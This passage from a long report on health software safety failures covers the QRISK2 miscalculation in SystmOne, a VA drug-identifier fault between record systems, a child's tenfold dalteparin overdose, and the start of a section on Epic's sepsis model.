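| 4 | High blood pressure, no drugs for it | Below 20% | 20% or more |

In a hypothetical case from March 2015, SystmOne misses the code for a 58-year-old man's rheumatoid arthritis and gives him a score of 9%. His GP tells him that he is just under the threshold and does not offer a statin. In June 2016 the repaired calculator gives 12%, which puts him in the second priority group. His GP confirms from his record that his blood pressure and cholesterol readings are recent, and phones him to explain the error. They discuss diet and exercise, and a statin if those don't bring his risk down.

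This was an efficient way to find people whose treatment might need to change, but it was less suited to finding those the error had already harmed. If the man had had a heart attack in January 2016, his doctors would almost certainly have put him on a statin. The first two groups would then have excluded him because he was taking the drug, and the third because his original score was below 10%. A patient who had taken a statin needlessly and stopped because of side effects would also have matched none of the statin groups. Ingrams had asked about patients who had already had a stroke or heart attack, but none of the four groups was designed to find them.

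Geddes's letter said that all patients with a clinically significant error should be told about it, how it had happened and what they could do. Some could be told at a routine visit. NHS England supplied template letters for patients who needed an appointment.

Many patients would have changed practice over the seven years. If a patient had moved to another practice that used SystmOne, the new practice did the review. HSCIC traced patients who had moved to practices with other software and sent the new practice each patient's NHS number, old score and recalculated score. The recalculation used only the records available to TPP, so for someone who had moved in 2012 it could well have missed several years of test results and diagnoses. The new score was enough to prompt the GP to check the patient's risk, but a treatment decision would have required another calculation from the current record.

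### Why the new score could not settle the old one

The man in the example went from 9% to 12%, but the error may not account for the whole difference. He was 15 months older by June 2016, and his blood pressure or smoking may have changed as well:

new score − original score = error in the original score + real change since then

His recorded score rose by 3 percentage points, from 9% to 12%, but different combinations of error and real change could explain that rise. If the error was 2 points and the real change 1, his score in 2015 should have been 11%, and his GP should have discussed a statin with him then. If the error was half a point and the real change 2.5, the correct score in 2015 was 9.5% and the original advice was right.

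The two parts can also cancel out. Suppose a woman's correct score in 2011 was 17%, but the calculator gave 21% and her GP prescribed drugs for mildly raised blood pressure. By 2016 her correct score might have risen to 21% as she aged. The comparison would then show no difference, although she had started treatment based on a wrong score. Geddes's statement that the average gap between old and new scores was "relatively small" is therefore only weak evidence that the original errors were small.

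Treatment makes the comparison harder still, because statins lower cholesterol, which is one of the inputs. A patient who scored 11% before starting a statin might score 8% in 2016 because the drug was working. The clinical directors suggested that GPs tell such patients frankly that nobody knew what their untreated score would be. Patients could then stay on the statin or try stopping it. Those who stopped could have their risk recalculated every year and start again if it rose above 10%.

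To find out what a score should have been, a reviewer would have to apply the corrected mapping to the record as it stood on the original date, using that year's version of QRISK2. This may be possible when the entries have reliable dates. But GPs sometimes add old diagnoses to a record years later, and the reviewer would have to leave out anything the practice did not know at the time.

NHS England did not ask practices to attempt this. It advised basing treatment on the current score, which makes sense because a patient's need for a statin in 2016 depends on their risk in 2016. The old score matters for other questions, such as whether the error contributed to a stroke in 2014 or how many people it harmed in total, but the review was not set up to answer them.

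### Getting practices to do the reviews

Practices had to open the reports to see which patients were affected. That summer NHS England warned that about half of the affected practices had not done so (Pulse, *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*). Andrew Green of the British Medical Association told local GP committees that it would be "difficult to defend" a practice that did not know who its affected patients were.

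The parties also disagreed about how much work was involved. TPP expected staff to deal with most patients from their records and described the workload as small. Ingrams agreed that recalculating a score was quick, but thought that any patient whose original treatment decision had been affected would need a consultation. He told Pulse that a practice could not simply put this kind of news in a letter.

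NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 for each affected patient, funded by TPP. This came to about £650 for an average practice, and would be £1.95 million for 300,000 patients. Practices that chose to sign up had until 31 May 2017 to review the records, tell patients the plan and claim the money, and until 31 October to start any treatment and sign a declaration that they had finished. NHS England could take the money back from a practice that did not sign the declaration.

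That October deadline came 16 months after the repair. Practices could have started in June 2016, and many patients had already been reviewed at a routine visit. But a patient in the top priority group, with a risk of at least 20% and no statin, could have waited more than a year for treatment without the practice missing a deadline in the payment scheme.

In the declaration, practices were asked for two numbers, the patients they had assessed and those who needed a consultation. National totals, which do not appear to have been published, could have been used to check TPP's claim that only a handful of patients needed to be seen. They would not have shown how many people started or stopped a statin, or how many had already had a heart attack or stroke, because practices were not asked for those figures.

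### Code mappings and fallbacks since 2016

In early 2023 EMIS, which supplies another widely used GP record system, warned of a problem similar to TPP's. Its software had moved to a newer coding standard, SNOMED CT, but its QRISK2 tool still relied on Read codes, so the calculator would miss diagnoses recorded under newer codes. EMIS told Pulse about the risk and at first planned to replace the tool with the online calculator.

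GPs objected to the extra work. QRISK3, the successor that NICE now recommends, was not built into their systems, and by 2025 using it online meant entering 22 items by hand. Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care at Imperial College London, warned that GPs would make mistakes copying the data and might calculate fewer scores. In 2023/24 GPs used the online QRISK3 for only 8% of their risk scores and QRISK2 for the rest. This suggests that a fallback can work well for a few weeks but poorly as a permanent arrangement.

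The 2016 incident has discouraged suppliers from building a replacement. Ardens, which makes templates for GP record systems, cites it among the reasons for not putting a QRISK3 calculator inside EMIS or SystmOne. The company sends users to the online version instead and warns them about human error there. This avoids the risk of another hidden mapping fault, but it also leaves many patients with scores from an older formula. There is also little sign that anyone would detect such a fault sooner today. PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* (2026) reports that few risk tools reach general practice and that nobody systematically evaluates the ones that do.

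A fallback can also give a different score from the tool it replaces. In September 2025 the calculators in Vision+, a tool used with a third GP record system, stopped working, and the supplier directed practices to QRISK3 online. INPS's *Vision+ QRISK2 & QRISK3 Calculators Not Available* (2025) warned that QRISK2 and QRISK3 sometimes give different scores. A patient close to the 10% threshold could therefore have been offered a statin during the outage but not the day before, with no change in their record. In 2016, by contrast, GPs who switched to the website were still using QRISK2, so a correctly entered patient got the score that SystmOne should have given.

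## US Veterans Affairs: drug checks that ran on wrong data

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, who can get care at any of them. In October 2020, a medical center in Spokane, Washington, became the first to replace the VA's old record software, VistA, with a commercial system from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. By the summer of 2022, five sites used the new system and 166 medical centers still used the old one. Veterans who went to both kinds of site had prescriptions in both systems. Their drug safety checks depended on data passing correctly between the two, and for 29 months some of those data were wrong.

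The main account is *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), by the VA Office of Inspector General. The inspectors learned of the data problem while examining a backlog of prescriptions in Columbus, Ohio.

### From the new record to the old one

VA gives every drug an identifying number, which software uses to tell what a prescription is for. The number was supposed to travel like this:

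1. A doctor at a new-record site prescribes a drug, and the new record stores it with its identifier.
2. The new record sends the details to the Health Data Repository, a national database that holds drugs and allergies from all VA records.
3. Later, a doctor at an old-record site prescribes something else for the same patient.
4. The old record fetches the identifiers from the repository and compares the new drug with the patient's other drugs and allergies. It warns the doctor of any interaction, allergy or duplicate.

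The fault was in the second step. VA's mail-order pharmacy fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. When it processed two or more prescriptions together, an error in Oracle's code could send records of different drugs to the repository under the same identifier. Patients still received the right drugs and the new record was correct, but the copy in the repository was wrong.

Suppose a woman takes warfarin to prevent blood clots and metformin for diabetes. Both arrive in one mail order, and the repository stores both under metformin's number. While visiting another state, she sees a VA doctor, who prescribes the antifungal fluconazole. Fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding, but the check finds only metformin and gives no warning. With other drug combinations, the same error could produce a warning about an interaction that didn't exist.

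At the Brigham, the amiodarone reminder failed because its rule still looked for an old code. The rules at VA sites still using the old record system would have worked unchanged with the right identifiers.

### Tests that stopped at the repository

VA's modernization office wrote the plan for testing the link, and Oracle carried it out. The tests focused on whether data reached the repository from the new record. Deputy Inspector General David Case told a House subcommittee that nobody had verified that the data were accurate when they reached users of the old record (*Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, 2024).

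In an end-to-end test, a tester would prescribe two drugs for a fictional patient at a new-record site and process both through the mail-order pharmacy. The tester would then open the same patient in the old record and order one drug that should cause a warning and another that should not. The test would have missed the fault if the patient had only one prescription or collected everything from the local pharmacy. Testers could hardly have guessed that processing two prescriptions together triggered the fault. But most VA prescriptions go by mail and many veterans take ten or more drugs, so a realistic set of test patients would probably have included the combination.

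While investigating the identifiers, VA also found that the link's specification covered the dispensing of a drug but omitted later events, such as a doctor stopping the prescription. This would explain why drugs that patients had stopped taking could still appear as active in the old record. Testing the link against its specification would not have revealed the omission, because the software did what the specification required. Somebody had to compare the drug list in the old record with what the patient was actually taking.

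### Discovery, patch and leftover data

On 31 March 2023, a prescriber at a site using the old health record saw a warning that a new drug would interact with one the patient had received from a site using the new record, but staff knew the two drugs do not interact. Later that day, VA's pharmacy informatics specialists and the repository's engineers found that different drugs had the same identifier. National leaders had received a written account by that evening, and Oracle installed a patch on 7 April.

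The fault went unrecognized for 29 months in Spokane and 11 in Columbus, where the new record went live later. It came to light because of a false alarm rather than a missing warning, and took a week to repair.

The patch corrected only prescriptions processed from that day on. VA asked Oracle to resend the earlier ones with the right identifiers, but in November 2023 VA's pharmacy council reported withdrawing the request. VA prescriptions last at most a year, so the council accepted that the wrong entries would expire by 7 April 2024. Patients who stayed on a drug would need a renewal, which would carry the correct identifier.

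In practice the wrong entries were due to stay longer. According to VA's reply to the inspectors, the repository would mark these records inactive only after 485 days, so the last of them would become inactive on 5 August 2024. Almost all of the recent prescriptions were still current in April 2023, so resending them then would have protected far more people than resending them in November. By November many of the prescriptions must already have come up for renewal, so waiting may have looked reasonable.

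### 120,000 patients or 250,000

The search for the cause turned up other faults in the same link. Some drug and allergy entries were missing from the repository, duplicated or incorrect. Allergy warnings could fail to appear or appear for the wrong drug. In June 2023 VA had no fix for these faults and could not tell which patients they affected, so it treated everyone with a relevant entry at a site using the new record system as at risk.

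| Group | Approximate number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifiers | 120,000 | Patients whose mail-order prescriptions reached the repository under a wrong number |
| Wrong identifiers and drugs from both kinds of site | 67,000 | Those among the 120,000 who also had prescriptions from an old-record site |
| At risk from any transmission fault | 250,000 | Everyone with a prescription or drug allergy recorded at a new-record site by September 2023 |

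The last figure comes from adding two groups and subtracting the overlap:

190,000 with a prescription + 126,000 with an allergy − 68,000 with both = 248,000

The 250,000 figure counts people who might have had a wrong or missing entry. Many of them may never have visited an old-record site, although the report's conclusion says they all received care at one. The 67,000 figure is closer to the number of patients actually at risk, because a check at an old-record site could have used their wrong identifiers. It may still be somewhat high, because doctors may have written some of the prescriptions from old-record sites before the wrong data existed, and VA OIG does not give the dates. VA did not know whether any of the 67,000 had been harmed.

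### Manual checks in place of automated ones

From 31 March 2023, VA told sites using the old record system to check new prescriptions by hand for anyone who had been a patient at a site using the new one. The prescriber first had to realize that the instruction applied to the patient, then find out which drugs the patient was taking, which could mean opening a separate read-only viewer that showed both records. The prescriber then had to look up possible interactions in a drug reference database.

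One VA official told the inspectors that it was common for veterans to take 10 to 20 drugs or more. For a patient on 15 drugs, one new prescription means checking 15 drug pairs for interactions. If the patient is admitted to hospital and a doctor has to prescribe all 15 again, there are 105 pairs to check (15 × 14 ÷ 2). A reference tool that accepts a whole list shortens the work, but somebody still has to enter the list correctly.

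The inspectors judged this fallback procedure unsustainable. The checks were long and complicated, and they relied on constant vigilance from people who were already making clinical decisions all day. VA's leaders also hadn't set up a way to confirm that frontline staff had received the instructions or were following them.

The small number of affected patients at each site probably made the checks easier to forget. If the 67,000 were spread evenly over 166 medical centers, each would have about 400, and a given prescriber might see one only occasionally. The automated check kept running, and nothing on the screen indicated that the absence of a warning was less reliable for these patients than for others. English GPs who lost their QRISK2 tool could at least use a website with the same formula.

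In June 2023 VA offered sites an optional reminder that identified patients from new-record sites. This was a sensible improvement because prescribers no longer had to remember to ask. VA later told the inspectors that it had monitored compliance and that every site had acknowledged the safety notice. An acknowledgment shows that someone at the site received the notice, but it is weak evidence that prescribers were doing the checks.

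Columbus gives some idea of the burden extra vigilance puts on staff. After the new record system was introduced there in April 2022, the average number of pending prescriptions rose from about 1,200 to nearly 4,000. The pharmacy hired nine more pharmacists, an increase of 62%. By August 2023 its staff had 184 national and local workarounds and instruction sheets to draw on. The share of pharmacy staff with at least one symptom of burnout rose from 54% in the 2021 staff survey to 75% in 2022, although the second survey began only five weeks after the change. One local leader told the inspectors that "humans are protecting against EHR error." This evidence doesn't measure how often manual checks fail, but it supports the inspectors' doubts about relying on more of them.

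### The patient whose prednisone was missing

In spring 2023, a Columbus patient entered a residential treatment program at a site that still used the old record system. The patient had post-traumatic stress disorder and a brain injury that caused a shortage of cortisol, a hormone needed to maintain blood pressure and blood sugar. Prednisone replaces the missing cortisol, and going without the drug can be life-threatening.

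Four days before admission, a pharmacist reviewed the patient's drugs with the patient, using the data available in the old record. Those data did not include the latest prednisone prescription, which was about a month old. The patient's spouse, who helped with medicines and memory, did not take part. On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner repeated the review, and the patient answered some questions with "I don't know." Prednisone seemed to have ended at least three months earlier, so the nurse practitioner did not order it.

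On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn, then angry, and asked for more prednisone. A nurse said it wasn't on the list. The patient felt faint and struggled to focus, but found the prescription on a mobile phone and showed it to the nurse. The patient went by ambulance to an emergency room, received prednisone and returned to the program that evening.

The cause was a missing prescription rather than the wrong identifiers, and Oracle's patch of 7 April would not have prevented it. Manual checks also failed, because the two people who reviewed the drugs were relying on an incomplete list and a patient with memory problems, and both missed the prednisone. The separate viewer would have shown the prescription.

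During the same admission, the software gave a false warning of an interaction between two other drugs. The nurse practitioner overrode it as a renewal of current treatment. The override was correct, but the nurse practitioner missed a possible sign that something was wrong with the data.

### A draft letter and no look-back review

When an event affects several patients and may have harmed them, or still could, VA policy calls for telling them. A national review team met in April and May 2023 to decide what to do about the transmission faults. In early June, an official involved in the team's work supported a look-back review, a formal review of whether to notify patients on a large scale, and instructions to help patients reduce their risk.

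In its memo of 21 June, the team instead proposed a general message about medication safety that VA would not classify as a disclosure. The team was still considering whether a look-back review was feasible. The draft letter mentioned "some issues" with how the two record systems communicated and asked patients to bring their medicines in their original containers to every appointment. That advice might well have helped the patient in the prednisone case, but the letter did not tell patients that the faults could harm them. One official told the inspectors that avoiding the word "disclosure" would let VA send fewer letters and skip notices to Congress and the media.

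The plan then stalled after the team emailed it to regional and local leaders in August, still marked as a draft, with no date and nobody named to send the letters. The team's director thought it was up to the leaders to proceed. In late October, a leader in Columbus told the inspectors that the facility had done nothing because the plan did not appear to be final. In December, a VA official knew of no comprehensive strategy for a look-back review.

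Staff in Columbus had managed to trace the patients affected by a different fault. Nurses there had pressed a button marked "complete", thinking it ended their review of a patient's drugs, but it canceled the drug orders. Staff found more than 1,000 canceled orders for nearly 550 patients. They had a list to start from because each canceled order was in the record, whereas a warning that never appeared leaves no such entry.

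VA could perhaps have reconstructed the missing warnings. The new record still held the correct drugs, so analysts could have rerun the checks on the 67,000 patients' prescriptions from old-record sites. Many interaction warnings matter little, so pharmacists would then have had to pick out the dangerous combinations and search those patients' charts for signs of harm. This would have been a reasonable start, although it would have taken a lot of work and would not have covered every transmission fault. The inspectors' report describes no attempt at it.

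### VA's reply and the closed recommendations

VA accepted all nine of the inspectors' recommendations. It planned to let the wrong identifiers lapse and to redesign the link by February 2025 so that it carried the missing information. It also planned a campaign by letter, text message and other means to encourage patients to bring their medicines to appointments. It promised only to "continue to explore options" for the look-back review. According to EHRIntelligence's *VA OIG Flags Medication Safety Issues with Oracle Health EHR System*, Oracle said it had inherited an unstable system, made pharmacy repairs its top priority and delivered them quickly.

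VA OIG has since closed all nine recommendations as implemented. It closed the one on notifying patients in November 2024, 19 months after the discovery, the one on correcting the data in February 2025, and the one on a look-back review in May 2025. The last of these required VA both to determine the need for a review and to carry one out, so its closure does not establish that anyone reviewed patients' charts. The inspectors' summary of the closures does not mention whether VA found any harm.

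### MIT's hazard analysis

In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for weaknesses in VA's decision support before they caused an incident. In this method, analysts map who or what controls each part of a system. For each action, they ask whether harm could follow if it doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or stops too soon. They then work out what could cause each of these problems.

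The study covered rules inside the new Oracle record, and its scenarios came largely from interviews with people who knew the system. In one scenario, which resembles the identifier fault, an outside clinic codes a treatment differently, so the drug is in the patient's file but triggers no interaction warning. In another, an overloaded server silently skips some rule checks, and clinicians see no alert. These are possible failures, and the study does not estimate how often they happen.

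Its findings about staffing and monitoring describe how VA was working at the time:

- Three or four people managed about 4,000 rules, roughly a third of them supplied by Oracle. VA was several versions behind on some of those.
- The team learned of broken rules mainly when clinicians chose to report them. Nobody routinely monitored how the rules performed.
- Detailed logs disappeared after 30 days, which made older faults hard to diagnose.
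- No one had formal responsibility for keeping a rule clinically correct after it went live. Many groups assumed that the technical team did.

The 30-day limit would be a serious obstacle in a case like the Brigham's, where researchers needed years of alert counts.

A rule can also work as intended and still be unsafe for some patients. One VA rule updates the weight used for drug doses whenever staff record a new measurement. Staff on hospital wards value this because doctors often forget to enter the weight. Cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy, but a routine visit to another clinic can change it, and they then have to review the treatment plan again.

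Thomas and colleagues recommend giving each rule a formal owner, monitoring outside changes such as new drug codes, and analyzing hazards before software goes into use. They found no government requirement for VA or its supplier to do a hazard analysis. In such an analysis of the old-record drug check in 2020, an obvious question would have been how a warning might fail to appear for a patient with prescriptions from another site. One possible cause is a wrong identifier, which could be tested for at the receiving end. This is easier to see in hindsight, and someone would still have had to decide which of many possible hazards to test.

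### The rollout in 2026

VA halted the rollout in April 2023, except at one site it shared with the Department of Defense, and resumed it in April 2026. According to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 testimony from GAO, Congress's audit office, 13 more sites went live within six months, and VA plans another 26 in 2027. Before the restart, the new record had reached only six sites in three and a half years. Once every site has the new record, the link between the two records will no longer exist. For the next few years, though, more veterans are likely to have prescriptions in both.

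VA Secretary Doug Collins told lawmakers that the restart had gone "flawlessly" but that the first sites still had problems to fix (Nextgov/FCW, *EHR restart was 'phenomenal' despite persistent challenges at initial sites*, 2026). In August, Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, asked VA about seven recommendations still open from three other inspections, which covered major system incidents, the rollout schedule and the import of records from outside clinics. In November, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* that a former Oracle employee alleged she had lost her job after warning of inadequate training and unresolved clinical problems.

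VA officials told GAO that the first four sites of 2026, all in Michigan, were generally meeting their performance targets. The officials took this as a sign that the sites could serve veterans as well as before. A survey of users was not yet complete. Targets measured at the new sites could easily miss a fault like the one in 2020, because Spokane's own record stayed correct while the wrong warnings appeared at other hospitals.

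## A tenfold overdose in an English hospital: the warning that never came

In March 2020 a four-year-old girl in an English hospital received five doses of a blood thinner, each ten times what her doctors intended. Nobody had set up a warning that could have caught the overdose, whereas the warnings at the Brigham and the VA had been set up but failed because of a changed code, a faulty edit or bad data. The main account is *Weight-based medication errors in children*, published in 2022 by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated patient-safety incidents in England without assigning blame.

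### From 1,520 units to 15,000

Felicity, as HSIB calls her, was on a children's heart ward. She had a complex heart condition and had recently suffered strokes and bleeding in the brain. On 10 March a scan showed a blood clot in her leg. A blood thinner would treat the clot but could make her brain bleed again. After weighing the risks, her specialists chose dalteparin at 100 units per kilogram of body weight, twice a day. This dose matched the British National Formulary for Children, the dosing guide British clinicians use.

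A junior doctor wrote the prescription late on the morning of Friday 13 March. He looked up the dose and did the calculation by hand:

15.2 kg × 100 units/kg = 1,520 units

He rounded this down to 1,500 units to make it easier to give. In the hospital's prescribing system, he picked a 15,000-unit prefilled syringe from a list meant for adults, and the software put 15,000 in the dose field. He meant to change it to 1,500 but either forgot or mistyped it. The design made this mistake easier. A pharmacist told the investigators that the menu always greyed out the product her team preferred for children.

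The doctor also typed "as per discussion with haematology" in a comment box. Nurses often queried doses, and at night they might have no doctor on the ward to ask. The haematologists had discussed the treatment, but not the dose that appeared beside the comment.

### The people who could have stopped it

| Time | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, after 11:48 | Pharmacist | Thinks the dose is high and opens the dosing guide, but sees "15" and does not register that it means 15,000. |
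| Friday afternoon | Pharmacy technician | Prepares 15,000-unit syringes from a worksheet that does not say the patient is a child. |
| Friday 19:08 | Nurses 1 and 2 | Nurse 2 questions the dose. Nurse 1 says pharmacy has confirmed it. First dose. |
| Saturday 06:35 | Nurses 3 and 4 | Nurse 4 remarks that the dose is very high, but the comment reassures her. Second dose. |
| Saturday 10:10 | Consultant | Discusses Felicity's drugs on the ward round without opening the prescription. |
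| Saturday 22:00 | Nurses 3 and 5 | Nurse 5 calls it a "whacking" dose and checks the guide. Third dose. |
| Sunday 06:18 | Nurses 3 and 5 | Fourth dose. |
| Sunday 09:50 | Specialist registrar | Leads the ward round without opening the prescribing system. |
| Sunday 17:50 | Nurses 6 and 7 | Find that the dose is outside the guide's range, but see that others have approved it. Fifth dose. |

Most of these people noticed that the dose was high but gave it anyway because of the comment and the pharmacist's approval and, after Friday, because other nurses had already given it. Nurse 1 also recalled hearing that someone in pharmacy had phoned to say the dose was high but approved. HSIB could not establish who made the call. Sick children on this ward often received doses outside the guide, so the nurses had a plausible explanation for the high dose.

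HSIB's human-factors adviser distinguished checking that a syringe matches the prescription from verifying that the prescription is right for the patient. The nurses did the first correctly, since the syringe held exactly what was prescribed. But their checks were not independent, because everyone relied on the same entry in the prescribing system. Even independent checkers find errors of this kind hard to catch. In a simulation that HSIB cites, nurses working alone caught a weight-based dosing error 9% of the time, and double-checking raised this only to 33%. Nurses working alone caught a wrong vial 54% of the time, and double-checking caught it every time.

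The pharmacist would normally have recalculated the dose. That Friday she was covering for a colleague and making up time after a distressing personal matter, and she approved the prescription from the pharmacy office instead of the ward. No pharmacist visited the ward at weekends. Another pharmacist was fairly sure that if the mistake had happened on a Monday, someone would have caught it by Tuesday morning.

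The new software had also removed some informal safeguards. Pharmacy worksheets used to be pink for children and yellow for adults, but the system printed them all on white paper. Consultants used to flip through the paper drug chart at the bedside, and some did not feel confident using the electronic version.

On Sunday night, Nurse 8 was fetching dalteparin for another patient when she noticed that Felicity's box had a purple band instead of the orange one she was used to. Around the same time, the doctor who had written the prescription examined Felicity because there was blood in her feeding tube. The explanation at that point was an irritated stomach lining. At about 03:00 Felicity vomited blood. Nurse 8 thought about the box during her break, then looked up the plan in the paper notes, calculated the dose and found the error, which had gone undetected for about 64 hours. It probably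 helped that she had become suspicious before she read the reassuring comment.

A doctor told the nurses to withhold the next dose. By the time the prescriber canceled the prescription at 08:14, one side of Felicity's face was drooping and she had had a short seizure. A scan showed a new bleed in her brain. She received an antidote after doctors discussed it at 21:45 that day, and had an allergic reaction to it. She went home in June. Her family told HSIB that she had not been able to walk or speak since, although she could do both before. HSIB concluded that the overdose contributed to the bleed. Her earlier strokes make it hard to say how much of her disability it caused.

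### How a dose-range check works

A dose-range check divides the prescribed dose by the patient's weight and compares the result with limits for that drug. For Felicity's prescription, the calculation would have been:

15,000 units ÷ 15.2 kg = 987 units/kg

If the hospital had set an upper limit of 120 units/kg, any dose for her above 15.2 × 120 = 1,824 units would have triggered a warning. The doctor could have prescribed the intended 1,500 units without one, but would have been warned about the 15,000. At 100 units/kg, 15,000 units is the dose for someone who weighs 150 kg.

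The check needs a correct weight, and nobody had entered Felicity's weight in the prescribing system. When the weight is missing, software can refuse to continue until someone enters it, or it can skip the check. If it skips the check without a message, the prescriber may not know that the dose went unchecked. A wrong weight can also make the check miss an overdose. If someone had typed 152 kg instead of 15.2 kg, the overdose would have worked out at 99 units/kg and passed.

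A fixed maximum dose can be checked without knowing the child's weight. Nurse 8 knew that children on the ward rarely received more than 5,000 units of dalteparin, and a cap at that level would have caught the error. A cap set for adults would have missed it, because 15,000-unit syringes are ordinary for adults. Even the 5,000-unit cap would miss a tenfold overdose in a 4 kg baby, whose intended dose of 400 units would become 4,000.

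The right dose range also depends on why the patient needs the drug, since doctors use less dalteparin to prevent a clot than to treat one. A limit high enough for both uses would miss some smaller errors. But even a limit of 300 units/kg, three times what Felicity needed, would have caught a tenfold overdose.

### What the software did and what staff expected

Hospitals could set up dose-range alerts in this system, but the NHS trust that ran the hospital appears not to have set one up for dalteparin. It told HSIB that doing so could be difficult because it would first have to decide how staff should record weights. Alert fatigue therefore does not explain why no warning appeared.

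The system also had a dose calculator, which the manufacturer considered essential for treating children. It needed the patient's weight, which nobody had entered, and the doctor had never heard of anyone using it. The calculator might not have helped much, because the doctor already had the right dose and made his mistake when entering it in the prescription. He would have had to copy the calculator's result into the prescription by hand too.

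The trust had chosen to build ready-made children's prescriptions for common drugs instead. These could have prevented the error, but pharmacists never approved one for dalteparin because the software could not determine how to round a dose that fell between two options.

The trust had used the system for adults since 2012 and introduced it on its first children's ward in May 2019. The live version lacked some features that staff had planned and tested. A national standard requires hospitals to manage the risks when they extend software to a new group of patients, but HSIB could not determine whether the trust had done another safety assessment. The manufacturer said it would have expected a written assessment of the risk of using adult lists for children, and HSIB found no sign of one.

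Clinicians expected more protection than they had. One prescriber thought that if the weight and dose didn't fit, "the system should say this doesn't add up". HSIB found that few clinical staff realized that alerts depended on how the trust had configured the software. Doctors assumed that a pharmacist had checked the dose, and one nurse assumed that a pharmacist had checked anything in the system.

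It is less clear whether these beliefs contributed to the overdose. The interviews took place after the event, and the doctor had looked up and calculated the dose himself rather than leaving it to the software. He may have read the final screen less carefully because he expected a warning, but an interview can't establish that. Experiments that remove an expected alert are a better test.

A warning would have been most useful to the doctor who wrote the prescription. He had just worked out that the dose should be 1,500 units, so he would very likely have recognized the mistake. The nurses who opened the dosing guide learned from it that the dose was too high, much as they would have from an alert, and still gave it. HSIB visited another hospital whose software would have stopped this prescription unless the prescriber deliberately overrode the warning.

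### Why hospitals switch warnings off

Not all hospitals had such protection. HSIB found that staff at Felicity's hospital and others could enter potentially fatal doses as tests without triggering an alert. One hospital had bought decision support that could apply dose ranges to only 30% of drugs, not including those it prescribed most, such as paracetamol. Its staff wrote their own rules for the ten most common drugs.

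Hospitals also turn off existing warnings. One trust told HSIB that it had disabled the lowest level of drug-interaction alerts because of alert fatigue. This can be reasonable when prescribers dismiss nearly every warning, as they did with the allergy alerts in Birmingham, Alabama, because removing the least serious ones may make the rest easier to notice.

Some of the disabled warnings would have mattered, however. Suppose a group of alerts fires 5,000 times a month and leads doctors to correct ten prescriptions. Switching the group off spares them 4,990 useless interruptions but also removes the ten useful warnings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious those ten errors were. Staff who don't know about the change may also assume a prescription is safe because no warning appeared. HSIB does not say whether the trust's decision harmed anyone.

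The trade-off can be eased for children's doses. On a ward that often prescribes outside the guide, a limit just above the usual dose would trigger many unwanted alerts. The ward could show those alerts as notes that doctors can dismiss, and reserve a hard stop for doses several times too high. The hard stop would seldom interrupt anyone but would catch tenfold errors, which HSIB says mostly come from misplaced decimal points.

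Another option is to change the number the software fills in. One trust that HSIB visited generally starts with a low dose, which the prescriber has to increase. A doctor who forgets will give too little of the drug, which can be dangerous for a patient with a clot but is usually easier to correct than a large overdose.

After the incident, the trust withdrew its children's services from the rollout while it prepared to introduce a different system, although HSIB says the overdose was not the direct reason for the withdrawal. HSIB's account mentions no review of past prescriptions for other children that had started from an adult dose. The ward had 17 beds and had used the system for ten months, so comparing past doses with the children's weights should have been manageable.

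### The review of November 2025

On 27 November 2025, HSIB's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), published a review of both bodies' past work that revisited the case. It screened 112 investigation reports from 2018 to 2025, found 63 that dealt with electronic patient records, and read 50 of those in full.

Like other case collections, the review gives no rate of harm, because investigators chose the incidents that seemed important or instructive. In 26 of the 63 reports, part of the problem was the lack of an electronic system. NHS England told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns*) that electronic records were a huge step forward from the often paper-based systems they replace. The review can't test that claim because it doesn't compare the two. Felicity's trust had brought electronic prescribing to the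 ward partly because of errors on paper charts.

The review is more useful for showing which problems recur. Of the 48 reports that HSSIB analyzed for problems with design and configuration, 21 described a function that was missing or did not work, and 19 concerned the effectiveness of alerts. Staff sometimes expected a safeguard because a similar system elsewhere had it. In other cases, as on Felicity's ward, features passed testing but never reached the live system.

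Hospitals had also created new risks, often without recognizing them, when they adapted software to local needs. Some digital teams lacked the staff or skills for the work, and clinicians could not always leave their patients to help with testing. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, from May 2026, found that England still had no core national safety standards for such software.

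Several reports described staff who had few ways to raise concerns about a system or felt that nobody listened. Felicity's ward kept a paper log of problems with the prescribing software, but the ward team could not remember any improvements from it. Some organizations took a lack of complaints as evidence that a system was working. In one case in the review, a hospital unit failed to send several patients' discharge summaries to their GPs over about a year, until a GP contacted the hospital. The hospital then reviewed all the affected summaries and found several near misses and one patient who had been harmed. GPs told HSSIB that on other occasions they had noticed missing summaries but had not told the hospital.

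Training was often brief and did not always reflect how staff used the software with patients. Nick Woodier, a senior investigator at HSSIB, said in Digital Health News' *Insufficient EPR training contributes to risk of patient harm* (2025) that staff had assumed systems would stop a wrong dose, when in fact the function was absent or badly configured. Training can correct that assumption, but it would have to cover the hospital's own settings, since hospitals using the same product may have different alerts switched on.

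HSSIB also found that training did not always cover what to do if the system failed, and that staff had few refresher courses when downtime procedures changed. The evidence for this may be thin, because the review's final analysis lists downtime as a theme in only one report. HSSIB planned a further investigation into how hospitals manage when their record systems go down, according to its *Ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems*.

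## The Epic sepsis model: weak performance found after wide adoption

Early antibiotics improve a patient's chances of surviving sepsis, but its first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of US patients, built a model to warn hospitals early. Unlike the software at the Brigham and the VA, it ran as its developers intended. But hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against their own hospital's patients and found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

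### From a score to an alert

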